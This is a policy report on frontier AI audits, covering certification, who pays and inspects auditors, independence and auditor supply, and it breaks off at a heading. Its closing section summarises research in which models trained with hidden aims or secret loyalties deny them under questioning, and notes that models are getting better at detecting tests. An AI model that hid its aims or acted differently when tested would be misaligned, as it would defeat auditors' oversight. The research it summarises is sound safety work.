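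Its most useful recommendation is to divide certification into separate tracks. A biologist could qualify to assess biological risks, and an accountant to trace decisions through company records, without either learning the other's job. A frontier audit team would then need the right combination of certificates. The lead auditor would still have to combine the team's findings, so she might need her own track.

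In its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025), Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology compared ways to improve the quality of assurance, including certifying professionals and accrediting firms. It favoured certifying professionals in the long run. Accrediting firms was harder to justify because there were few agreed standards to accredit them against. The department planned to bring organisations together to prepare for professional certification with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

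An exam written before anyone has agreed on the skills auditors need will tend to test whatever is easy to mark, such as definitions and the text of laws. Agreeing on the skills first helps avoid this, though it delays certification. Britain can wait because it doesn't require frontier developers to have audits, but Illinois developers must hire auditors from 2028, whether or not a suitable certificate exists by then.

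### Does naming auditors improve their work?

Publishing names could help even without a test of competence, because people may take more care when others can trace mistakes to them. The best evidence comes from accounting, where Britain and the United States both changed their rules so that the public could see which partner led each audit.

British law began requiring lead partners to sign audit reports in their own names for financial years starting from April 2008. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared company accounts before and after the change. After it, profits depended less on unusual accounting estimates, and fewer companies reported profits that only just met a target. Auditors also qualified their opinions (recorded a reservation about the accounts) more often. These are all signs of stricter auditing. Audit fees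 rose as well, possibly because auditors did more work or charged for the extra risk.

The timing is a problem for this study because the rule took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful and more companies were in trouble. Carcello and Li compared British companies with companies elsewhere to allow for this, but the crisis didn't affect every country in the same way.

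The Netherlands introduced a similar requirement earlier. *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) found no evidence that the requirement improved audits there.

Since early 2017, accounting firms in the United States have had to file a PCAOB document called Form AP that names an audit's lead partner. The partner doesn't personally sign the audit report. Anyone can search the forms online to see which audits a partner has led. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared how much audits changed at companies the rule affected with how much they changed at companies where it should have made less difference. It found little evidence that naming partners improved audits in the short run.

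*Do Investors Care Who Did the Audit?* (Doxey, Lawson and colleagues, 2021) found little sign that investors reacted to the information on the forms either.

The studies suggest that naming auditors has a small or uncertain effect, but they don't rule out a larger one for AI. US accounting partners already faced inspections, lawsuits and internal reviews by colleagues who knew who had led each audit, so a public name added little. AI auditors face much less of this scrutiny. There are also so few frontier audits that anyone interested could remember who led each one.

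But publishing an auditor's name helps only if people discover the auditor's mistakes, as they do when a company has to correct its accounts. A danger that an auditor misses in an AI model may stay hidden. The accounting studies also measure whether qualified people worked harder, and extra effort wouldn't enable our chatbot builders to judge biological risk.

AB 1405 does less than either accounting rule to identify individual auditors. The "AI auditor" that signs the report can be a company, so readers may not learn who led the work. The agency could cheaply improve the register by listing each covered audit with its lead auditor, as Form AP does. Buyers could then notice if one person led three audits and each client later had a serious incident that the audit should have caught.

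### Objections to stricter credentials

NTIA warns that credentials can shut out capable people if too few bodies award them or the requirements are too strict. In the invented example, the review of past work excluded 12 competent firms. In a market with only a handful of specialist evaluators, losing even one or two would noticeably reduce the supply of qualified auditors. A rule requiring ten years of audit experience would exclude METR and favour the Big Four, while one requiring published research on AI safety would probably exclude the Big Four and favour METR.

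The American Institute of CPAs, which represents accountants, told NTIA that auditors should have professional licences, ethical standards and outside quality control. Accountants already have all three, so they would gain an advantage over newcomers if governments copied their system. The advice may still be right, but this advantage is a reason to base licences on what a team can do rather than on its members' profession. Separate licensing tracks would help, as would provisional licences for new firms that work under an experienced lead auditor.

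Credentials might also give good newcomers a way to show developers they can be trusted, which they currently lack. A group of AI policy experts told NTIA that government involvement in credentialing could reduce the cost and security risks of giving auditors access. A developer has reason to worry about showing its source code to an unknown start-up. If a public body had already checked the start-up's staff and computer security, the developer would have less excuse to insist on a familiar firm.

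A weak credential can also make a bad auditor look respectable. This danger is most serious for the register, since the founders in our example could truthfully advertise a number issued by the State of California. The agency could reduce the problem by requiring auditors to state in every advertisement and report that California has not tested their competence. Some readers would ignore the warning, just as some organisations accept security reports without reading them. Insurers and large customers are more likely to notice it, and they have the most influence over developers.

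NTIA suggests that openness about an audit's methods and goals may be the most important check on quality, whether or not the auditor has credentials. If the method is published, an outside expert can criticise a bad test even when the auditor holds every available certificate. This works only if somebody with the right skills takes the time to read it, which seems realistic for about eight frontier audits a year but much less so for thousands of audits of hiring software.

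State credentials could also divide a small market. BSA, the software trade group, opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 in 2025. By 2029 an auditor of one developer might have to register in California, meet a separate competence requirement in Illinois and perhaps hold a licence in Virginia. Another form is quick to fill in, but several different practical exams would take specialists away from audits, and a nonprofit might decide to work in only one state.

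SB 813 partly prevents this by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing professional standards where practicable, and to accept audits done for substantially similar requirements if they also satisfy California's own. Mondaq expects companies that already have audits under frameworks such as ISO 42001 or SOC 2 to benefit, though they would have to compare the requirements and fill any gaps. California could safely accept such an audit as evidence about who has access to a developer's servers, but it should ask for new work on whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

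## Who should choose, pay and inspect the auditors?

A competent auditor may still do careless work if her client prefers it, and in most industries the client chooses and pays the auditor. In the best experiment on the subject, auditors became much more honest after someone other than the client chose them, paid them and checked a sample of their work. The frontier AI industry could adopt the same way of choosing and paying auditors fairly easily. Checking their work is harder, because most of the people qualified to check frontier audits would also be doing them.

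### Why the company usually pays

The auditee-pays model is common because it needs no public money or new agency, and it lets a developer pick an auditor it trusts with its secrets. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

Illinois forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, but this doesn't remove the bias. Suppose an auditor makes $1 million in profit from each yearly audit of a developer. A lenient report gives her a 90% chance of winning next year's contract, and a harsh one gives her 50%. This year's fee is the same either way, but the harsh report costs her an expected $400,000 of next year's profit.

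Auditors may be biased without knowing it. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that people cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. They also cite two studies of credit-rating agencies. In one, the team that monitored an agency's existing ratings judged more accurately than the more commercially minded team that issued them. The other compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

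One common safeguard limits the share of an audit firm's income that may come from a single client. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries typically set the limit at 10% or 15%. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need seven clients of equal size to stay under 15%. Only about eight such developers exist, so at most one firm could do this. The others would need a lot of work from other kinds of clients, or a looser limit.

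In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues list alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors: payment by insurers, by regulators from a common pool, by businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, or by the whole industry through a levy. They don't recommend any of these yet because there is so little evidence, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026. Illinois and California have since passed laws that let developers keep paying their auditors.

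Payment by insurers or regulators may deserve particular attention. An insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk, so it has a reason to want an accurate audit. But every policy has a limit. An insurer that covers $100 million of a $10 billion disaster bears only 1% of the loss, so it has only a weak incentive to prevent the very worst outcomes. Businesses that use AI would want to know whether a model is reliable, but might care less about whether thieves could copy it.

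A levy would be cheap. Even if each of the eight developers had only the $500 million in revenue that brings it under the Illinois act, a 0.2% levy would raise $8 million, enough to pay for eight audits at $1 million each. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund of this kind. An independent organisation would run it, partly to ease competition-law concerns about rivals pooling money. To qualify, assessors would need good security and a record of testing models.

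### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly pollution audits of its dirtier factories since 1996. On paper, its rules were stricter than any in Illinois. Each audit team had four members with relevant degrees and needed a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report.

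The plants chose and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked the results. Plants reported paying about $480 for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around $800. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants that were subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly put 233 plants under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

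- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid every auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

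Near the end, the engineers also took readings at some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the two.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, while the engineers found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

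Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly at the plants under the new one. So the old system's false reports came mostly from bad incentives, not a lack of skill.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of that gap. It shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped, though the researchers believe those readings were genuine. Nearly all of the improvement was at the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator often threatened to close plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, or cut off their power, but was much gentler with smaller violations.

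The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't assign the bonus at random. They doubt that higher pay would have achieved much without the repeat readings, since an auditor could simply have kept the money. They also warn that two years may be too short to judge the new system, because the engineers might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

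### What carries over to frontier AI

The main lesson from Gujarat applies well to AI audits. Auditors there were already qualified, could serve a client only for a limited time, and risked losing their certificates, but this was not enough to make their audits honest. This is a reason to doubt that California's register or Illinois's competence rule will produce honest audits while developers choose and pay their auditors.

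Random assignment is harder when so few firms can audit AI developers. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were active in the first year and 34 in the second, and more volunteered than the experiment needed. If five firms could audit frontier developers and only two had no conflict with OpenAI, an official would have only those two to choose from. A busy nonprofit such as METR could also turn the job down.

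Changing auditors every year would also be wasteful, because learning how a lab works takes weeks. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have a lot to learn about each client. An auditor with a fixed three-year term that the developer can't end early would have little to fear from writing a harsh report in the first year.

The repeat measurements are the hardest part to copy in AI audits. The engineers used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, so a large gap between their readings was strong evidence of a false report. Someone could similarly check an AI auditor's work on access to the model weights by retrieving the access list again. But if two experts disagree about whether a model is hiding its aims, there is no comparable measurement to settle the disagreement.

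The engineers also came from colleges certified to audit a dirtier class of factory, so they would never compete for the audits they were checking. Frontier AI has no obvious equivalent. The UK's AI Security Institute comes closest, since it has a large technical staff and doesn't sell audits, but to check audits of the American companies it would need their agreement or an arrangement with a US regulator.

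A small market has one possible advantage. Duflo and colleagues think auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations. However, they add that recent American history shows this incentive isn't enough without oversight.

### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

The United States kept the auditee-pays model after Enron but created an inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), in 2002. The board decides who may audit listed companies, inspects audits, and can fine or bar auditors. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a fee.

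Inspectors can't look at every audit. According to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, they pick most of the audits they inspect because those look risky, and choose some at random. They check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support her opinion. If she didn't, the audit goes into Part I.A of a public report. As the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte, being listed there doesn't necessarily mean that the client's accounts were wrong.

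The law lets the PCAOB publish its criticisms of how a firm controls the quality of its audits only if the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months, according to its report on KPMG (PCAOB, 2026). On 1 September 2026 it released such criticisms from two earlier reports (PCAOB, 2026). The threat of publication gives firms a reason to improve, but a year of secrecy would be too long in AI, where a developer might hire the same auditor again before learning about the criticism.

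The Big Four's inspection results have improved. Thomson Reuters reports that inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits they reviewed in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At the next two firms, the 2025 rates were 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton.

It is hard to tell how much of this improvement is real. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that the shift is due to chance at 1 in 14,000. Either the audits improved, or the inspectors changed their methods or became more lenient. The post calls it odd that the PCAOB hasn't explained such a success, since the board issued a press release with the previous year's results. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* notes that most of the board is new and the inspection programme has also changed.

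Some evidence suggests that the audits did improve. Bloomberg Law's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025) reports that in September 2025, before the current chairman took over, the acting chair described a fall in serious flaws and credited the firms' efforts over several years. But Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that the share of inspected listed-company audits with problems has risen since 2022 across 52 jurisdictions combined. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, warns against comparing one year's results with another's because inspectors concentrate on selected audits and areas of risk, a caution that applies to improvements as well as declines.

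The rates for brokers' auditors are far worse. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66% of the audits that inspectors picked in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before. So inspectors can keep finding bad work without stopping it. BF Borgers, for example, kept attracting clients despite very poor inspection results.

Politicians can also weaken an inspector. Canadian Accountant reports that the PCAOB recently survived a serious attempt to abolish it, but its budget fell by 9% and its staff by about 5%. The salaries of its chair and board members fell by roughly half, and the fee that funds it dropped by 18.4% to $306 million. In July the PCAOB appointed a council to advise on modernising inspections.

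### An inspector for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, a nonprofit that would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. A government would approve its standards. As a nonprofit, it could pay more than a government does, which would help it compete with AI labs for staff. To stop the AI or auditing industry from capturing it, many of its board members would come from outside both. Several governments could share the power to appoint and remove board members, so that no single government controlled the body.

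One suggested inspection method is to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. This goes further than reading the first auditor's files, and it would show how often two auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. With only about eight audits a year, the inspecting body could inspect them all, so a fall in deficiencies could not be the result of picking easier cases.

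Staffing the inspector could leave too few specialists for the audits. The earlier estimate was that light audits need eight full-time specialists in dangerous capabilities and alignment, and that 20 without conflicts of interest are available, each for half their time. Repeating a fifth of that work would take 1.6 full-time specialists. If the inspector hired two of the 20, the other 18 would still supply the equivalent of nine full-time specialists, which is enough. If it hired five, the other 15 would supply only 7.5, which is too few.

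On these made-up numbers, an inspector of light audits could have only a few specialists. Two people would struggle to cover biology, hacking and alignment. Deep audits would be short of specialists even before the inspector hired anyone.

### Other designs

#### A clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) comes closest to the Gujarat system. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit audit firms, collect fees from AI companies, and assign an auditor to each audit. The fees would also help new audit firms enter the market. AI companies would no longer choose or directly pay their auditors, so an audit firm could write a harsh report without risking its next contract.

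The main weakness is that the fee is opt-in. Developers that expect a good report have the most reason to join, and those that dislike their assigned auditor might leave. A law could fix this by accepting only audits that the clearinghouse assigns. Developers would also have to show their secrets to a firm they didn't pick, so the clearinghouse would need to vet auditors' security as carefully as their skill.

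Another difficulty is that politicians could put pressure on the clearinghouse, as they have on CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. The proposal uses the same concern to argue for private auditors under federal oversight, since it says recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent.

#### Licensed verifiers

California's expert panel wants the state to license independent verification organizations, and advocates want a national system. Fathom, which promotes the idea, organised a briefing for congressional staff and others in December 2025. Its *Congressional Briefing* argues that a marketplace would reward rigour and better methods, and that the country should build one before a crisis forces it to.

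Competition could be useful because nobody yet knows the best way to audit a frontier model. If the government set the outcomes and let private firms work out how to check them, methods could improve faster than an official rulebook would. Private firms could also pay market salaries.

Audit firms that compete for developers' business may try to win it by being easy to work with, as the credit-rating agencies did. The regulator can threaten to withdraw their licences, but that threat isn't very believable in a small market. If only three firms hold a licence, withdrawing one removes a third of the country's auditors, so a regulator that needs all three will be tempted to issue a warning instead.

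#### Audits by public bodies

Stein and colleagues found that government does more of the auditing itself where mistakes could badly hurt outsiders, the risks are uncertain, the information is sensitive and checking is expensive. In American aviation, public bodies help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only checks the auditors. Tests of a frontier model's inner workings look much more like aviation audits, so Stein and colleagues recommend involving public bodies directly in those tests.

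The study describes what governments do but doesn't measure how well each system works. The case for public audits therefore rests mainly on incentives. A civil servant doesn't need the developer's business next year, and a government can give her a security clearance and a legal right to see the evidence.

Public inspectors can fail too. The High Court in Gujarat brought in private auditors because the state's own inspections didn't seem to be working. CAISSI tests models but can't publish the results. A government that uses AI for defence, or wants its own companies to beat China's, may also prefer not to find serious faults in the models it inspects.

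*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a second memo from the Federation of American Scientists, suggests a compromise in which federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, would serve as independent assessors in the government's classified tests of how good models are at hacking. The presidential order that set up these tests lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The centres don't depend on developers' money, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. They also already have secure buildings and technical staff. The proposal doesn't cover audits of whole companies, but it would draw on experts whom the AI evaluators haven't already hired.

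#### Liability

A legislature could instead let victims sue an auditor whose careless work contributed to their injuries. This requires no new agency, and a court can use evidence that emerged after the accident, which an inspector does not have.

The threat of a lawsuit is only as large as what the auditor owns. The auditor in an earlier example could save $2.7 million by doing an empty audit. If her firm has only $5 million, a court can't take more than that, whether the damage is $50 million or $5 billion. If she cared only about money, she would do the careful audit only if she thought an empty one had more than a 54% chance of losing her the whole $5 million. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would want to know how she works before covering her.

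Brundage and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, that auditors, which are far smaller than developers, may refuse to audit the riskiest systems if one mistake could ruin them. A developer might also sue an auditor whose honest criticism lowered its share price. Such lawsuits could easily be more common than lawsuits over lenient audits, because a developer notices a harsh report at once, while the victims of a lenient one may never learn that the audit was careless.

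One proposal is a "safe harbour", which would protect auditors from lawsuits if they act in good faith and follow established best practice. It would have to be narrow, or victims could find that neither the developer nor the auditor was responsible. It would also need an agreed account of best practice.

### When everyone comes from the same small pool

Any of these designs could end up drawing both auditors and inspectors from the same few dozen specialists. The inspectors would then be judging former colleagues and possible future employers. They may also miss the same problems as the auditors. If both learned the same test for hidden aims and the test doesn't work, repeating it won't reveal the auditors' mistake.

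| Design | Specialists it takes away from auditing | Does it still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse | Few, mainly to accredit firms | Largely: developers lose control of the money, but there are few auditors to assign |
| Licensed verifiers | Some, to judge applicants | Poorly: the regulator can't afford to lose a firm |
| Inspector like the PCAOB | Two or more | For records, yes; for technical judgements, only partly |
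| Public audits | Dozens, perhaps hundreds | Only if government recruits from outside the pool |
| Liability | Almost none before a lawsuit | Partly: it comes after the harm, and expert witnesses are scarce too |

The clearinghouse does best because choosing and paying an auditor are mostly administrative jobs. An official doesn't need to understand language models to pick a name from a list of accredited firms and pay the bill. That also makes the clearinghouse the easiest reform to start with, though it won't help if none of the firms on the list is competent.

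Inspectors can also check a good deal without being specialists. An accountant can check whether the auditor interviewed the people she lists, whether she tested the model version named in the report, and whether a reviewer had time to read what he approved. Checks like these would have exposed BF Borgers, but they won't catch an auditor who worked honestly and used a bad test for biological danger.

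Inspectors could catch some of those auditors by planting faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. An inspector could arrange for an AI developer to leave a known flaw in a test copy of a model, or a false entry in a set of access logs, and see whether the auditor finds it. The inspector already knows the right answer, so she doesn't have to be a better investigator than the auditor. A few specialists could prepare the flaws for all eight audits, but one or two people at each developer would have to know about them and keep them secret.

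## How can the number of competent auditors grow without loss of independence?

The quickest way to find someone who can audit OpenAI's safety tests is to hire a person who recently ran them. She knows which logs matter and which tests the team rushed. She may also own OpenAI shares, have friends on the team and be reluctant to report flaws in her own work. Independence rules exclude people like her, who hold much of the available expertise in such a small field.

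Latham & Watkins expects Illinois's competence and independence requirements to shrink the pool of candidates significantly in the short term. But most independence rules apply to one company at a time, and they can be stricter for the person who signs the report than for the rest of the team. This leaves more room to enlarge the pool than one might first expect from the conflict between competence and independence.

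### Three rules that shrink the pool

#### Cooling-off periods

The 12-month bar in California's AB 1405 excludes few people because it covers only the matters someone was responsible for at the organization being audited. Its main drawback is that former employees know the organization best during the year when they can't audit their old work there.

Earlier drafts were stricter. According to the bill's history on CalMatters, one version would have barred auditors from auditing any company that had employed them in the previous 12 months, whatever their job there. It would also have made them wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the company they audited. The final law only forbids them to seek, negotiate or accept such a job while they are working on the audit. An evaluator could therefore give a developer a lenient audit and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

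Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods both for people who move from a lab to auditing and for those who move from auditing to a lab. A wait after auditing reduces the supply of expertise less than a wait before it, because it doesn't stop anyone from auditing. It might still deter people who hope to work at a lab later.

#### Shares in the auditee

Many experts own shares in frontier developers, and Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding them all could leave too few auditors. An expert can sell shares in Google or Meta within minutes, but shares in a private company are harder to sell because the company usually restricts who may buy them and when. Those restrictions also give the company some power over a former employee who is waiting to sell. If she holds $2 million of its shares and a harsh audit report would lower their value by 5%, writing it would cost her $100,000.

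Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the audited company and that everyone else on the team disclose any stake they have. They leave harder cases, such as index funds that include AI companies, to later standards. The rules should also cover shares in rivals, since an auditor who owns part of Anthropic could profit from a harsh report on OpenAI. The safest rule would bar lead auditors from owning a direct stake in any frontier developer.

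Requiring only lead auditors, rather than all auditors, to be free of conflicts would greatly increase the supply. In the earlier illustration, 20 of the 50 specialists outside the labs had no conflicts, which gave the equivalent of ten full-time specialists. If the other 30 could work under independent leads after disclosing their conflicts, the total would rise to 25. Deep audits would need 40, so looser rules alone can't supply enough specialists.

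#### Dependence on one client

With only about eight developers to audit, hardly any firm could earn all its income from frontier audits and keep each client within the usual limit of 10% or 15% of that income. A firm would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to meet the 15% limit, and ten to meet the 10% limit.

Most firms will therefore need other income. The total revenue a firm needs is the fee for one audit divided by the limit.

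| Fee for one frontier audit | Revenue needed at 10% | Revenue needed at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $10 million | $6.7 million |
| $1.8 million | $18 million | $12 million |
| $7 million | $70 million | $47 million |

The limit is therefore hardest to meet for the deepest audits. A Big Four firm would meet it easily, but a start-up with one client could not. Brundage and colleagues think frontier AI may need a higher limit.

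The international ethics code for accountants lets a firm earn more than 15% of its fees from one listed client for a few years. The firm must disclose this and may need an outside review of its work, and it must normally give up the client after five consecutive years above 15%. A similar rule would let a new AI audit firm start with two clients without depending on them permanently.

### Former lab staff in limited roles

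Brundage and colleagues suggest that, when a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, recent lab employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task. For example, a former weapons tester could explain how the company's tests work and re-run some of them, while somebody else decides whether the results support the company's conclusion. The audit report should disclose the arrangement prominently and justify it.

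Hiring a developer's former testers to audit it would add skilled people within weeks, mostly for the cost of their salaries. But from 2029 this would often be illegal in California, because AB 1405's 12-month bar applies to any individual the firm assigns to the audit, including subcontractors with a small role. The firm could still interview a former tester as a witness and check her account against the logs. Her confidentiality agreement might prevent that unless the developer waived it, so a legislature could require the waiver.

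Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that a lead auditor might contribute only a name while a subcontractor does all the real work. They think this is another reason to make lead auditors sign their findings. An inspector could also ask the lead auditor to defend the main conclusions without the subcontractor present.

### Consortia

A consortium of accountants and evaluators doesn't increase the number of specialists, but it saves the existing ones time. If staff at an evaluator such as METR don't have to trace approvals or assemble the audit file, they can spend the whole project evaluating the models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that large professional firms subcontract to specialist evaluators under "flow-down" agreements, which bind the subcontractor to duties in the main contract, such as confidentiality.

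The Illinois act allows this, since an auditor may contract with safety experts instead of employing them. But the act also requires experience of doing so, which a firm that signs its first such contract in January 2028 may not have. Firms would be wise to do some joint work in 2027.

Latham & Watkins suggest that developers also consider firms that already audit cybersecurity or algorithms. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, sells accredited AI assurance, according to the disclosure in *Schellman CEO* (2026), an article by its chief executive, Desai. Firms like this have other clients, so they should be able to meet the limits on dependence more easily than a new specialist could.

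A team drawn from several organisations is more likely to have a conflict of interest than a single firm, because each member brings its own ties to developers. Suppose each organisation has a 30% chance of a disqualifying tie to any given developer. A single firm would be eligible for 70% of the audits. If the ties were independent, a team of four would be eligible for only 24% (0.7⁴).

Large firms do have such ties. PwC agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would make Anthropic's Claude available to about 470,000 employees. Using a developer's product seems tolerable, much as an accountant who audits Microsoft may write her report in Word. Reselling it is harder to defend, because the firm earns more when the product sells well. Teams formed for each audit would handle these conflicts of interest better than permanent consortia, because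 the lead could replace a member that had one.

### Training academics and beginners

Universities offer the largest pool of people who already have many of the technical skills. Brundage and colleagues propose extra training for graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors, who would also benefit from the income. A hundred academics working one day a week would equal 20 full-time auditors, though that schedule suits analyzing test results better than doing confidential work on a developer's premises. According to the text on GovBuddy, California's SB 813 counts academic institutions as possible auditors, so a university could apply to become an independent verification organization.

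Academics can have conflicts of interest too. A professor may rely on a developer for computing power, and a doctoral student may want a job there after graduating. California's ban on job negotiations during an audit won't stop the student from hoping for one later. A university could require staff to disclose support from developers, and have students audit only companies that don't fund their department.

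Irwin reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (2026) that too few people have the skills to staff a strong regime such as the one proposed in Massachusetts, which would give verifiers advance access to models and the power to question companies. Training more people may take longer than many realise. Krywko adds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A course written now might need revision before its first students finish, which is a reason to teach people partly through real audits.

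Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme that would allow the number of competent auditors to grow without loss of independence. Its basic tier would cover AI systems, audit method and ethics. Auditors could then add endorsements in fields such as alignment or biosecurity. People without accreditation could gain practice by doing limited work, such as technical analysis.

Supervision takes experts away from audits at first. If the ten full-time specialists in the illustration spent a fifth of their time on trainees, the equivalent of eight would remain for audits, just enough for light audits in 2028. In 2027, however, Illinois won't yet require audits, so training would displace far fewer of them. If each of the 20 people who fill those ten posts took one trainee, and half of the trainees stayed in auditing at half time, the pool would gain the equivalent of five full-time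 specialists.

Beginners can also practise without seeing a developer's secrets. NTIA listed prizes, competitions, datasets and computing power among the ways the federal government could support independent auditing. A public contest to find planted faults in open models would combine all four, and audit firms could recruit from the winners.

### Secondments and public institutes

In a secondment, an employee works for another organisation for a fixed period and then returns. An accounting firm could send staff to the UK's AI Security Institute for a year, and the institute could send testers to the firm to learn audit methods. Few people would move, but each would return with skills their colleagues lack. Public institutes also train people who later leave for audit firms, which inconveniences the institutes but increases the supply of private auditors.

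Secondments from the labs are riskier. An OpenAI researcher on loan to an audit firm would expect to return to OpenAI, so she shouldn't audit it. If she audited Anthropic instead, she might bring its secrets back to OpenAI. It would be safer for her to teach auditors or build models for them to practice on.

Brundage and colleagues point out that export controls could also prevent foreign staff from seeing some of an American lab's information. Other countries may want to keep their experts at home. Jefferson Public Radio reports that nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations.

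### Legal protection for good-faith testing

People learning to find dangerous behaviour in a model have to provoke that behaviour, which a developer's terms of service may forbid. Brundage and colleagues warn that researchers may avoid useful tests for fear of losing their accounts or being sued. Many software companies already have policies protecting people who responsibly report security flaws, and AI developers could adopt similar ones without waiting for a law.

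Such a safe harbour would cover testers who follow disclosed rules, report their findings responsibly, and don't steal or misuse sensitive information. It would place little burden on developers and let students and small firms practise without asking permission for each project. It would also support independence, because developers could no longer punish critics by closing their accounts. But developers could withdraw a voluntary policy when it became inconvenient, and criminals might pose as researchers. An independent body could verify testers' identities so that developers wouldn't choose their own critics.

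Auditors working under contract would still need a narrow statutory safe harbour against lawsuits over honest findings, which California's two auditor laws don't provide.

### AI tools that do part of the audit

If AI tools could do a specialist's work, the shortage would matter much less. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested three AI agents on models with planted faults. The first agent investigated a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden aim. It had tools like those used by the human teams who had studied the model earlier, and it found the aim in about 13% of single investigations and in 42% when it combined the findings of many. The second wrote tests for a particular behaviour, and its tests distinguished altered models from normal ones 88% of the time. The third held hundreds of exploratory conversations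 and found seven of ten planted behaviours.

These tools can produce useful leads, but a clean result is weak evidence that a model has no hidden aim. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden aim, and a tool finds 42% of those aims with no false alarms. If it finds nothing in a model, the chance that the model has a hidden aim falls only from 10% to about 6%. A positive finding is more useful, because a human can check the evidence for it.

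*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of faults. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and doesn't admit to it when asked. Some tools that worked well by themselves failed to help an AI agent that used them. Success also varied greatly with how the researchers planted the behaviour, so a high score on planted faults may not predict success at finding faults that arise by accident.

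The models behind these tools have improved a lot since 2025, so newer agents may well do better, but the models they examine have also become better at detecting tests. Anthropic staff helped to write both studies, so some of the best evidence on these tools comes partly from a company they might be used to audit.

#### What the tools cost

METR used roughly $400,000 worth of free model access in its investigation at OpenAI, where AI agents did much of the reading. At AVERI's planned spending per person, that amount would pay for one person for about ten months, far more than the 18 person-days the team spent on site.

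AI tools replace some scarce experts with computing power, which money can buy. This is worthwhile for an auditor who can afford it. If the company being audited supplies the computing power for free, the auditor works faster but becomes more dependent on that company.

#### Who checks the tool?

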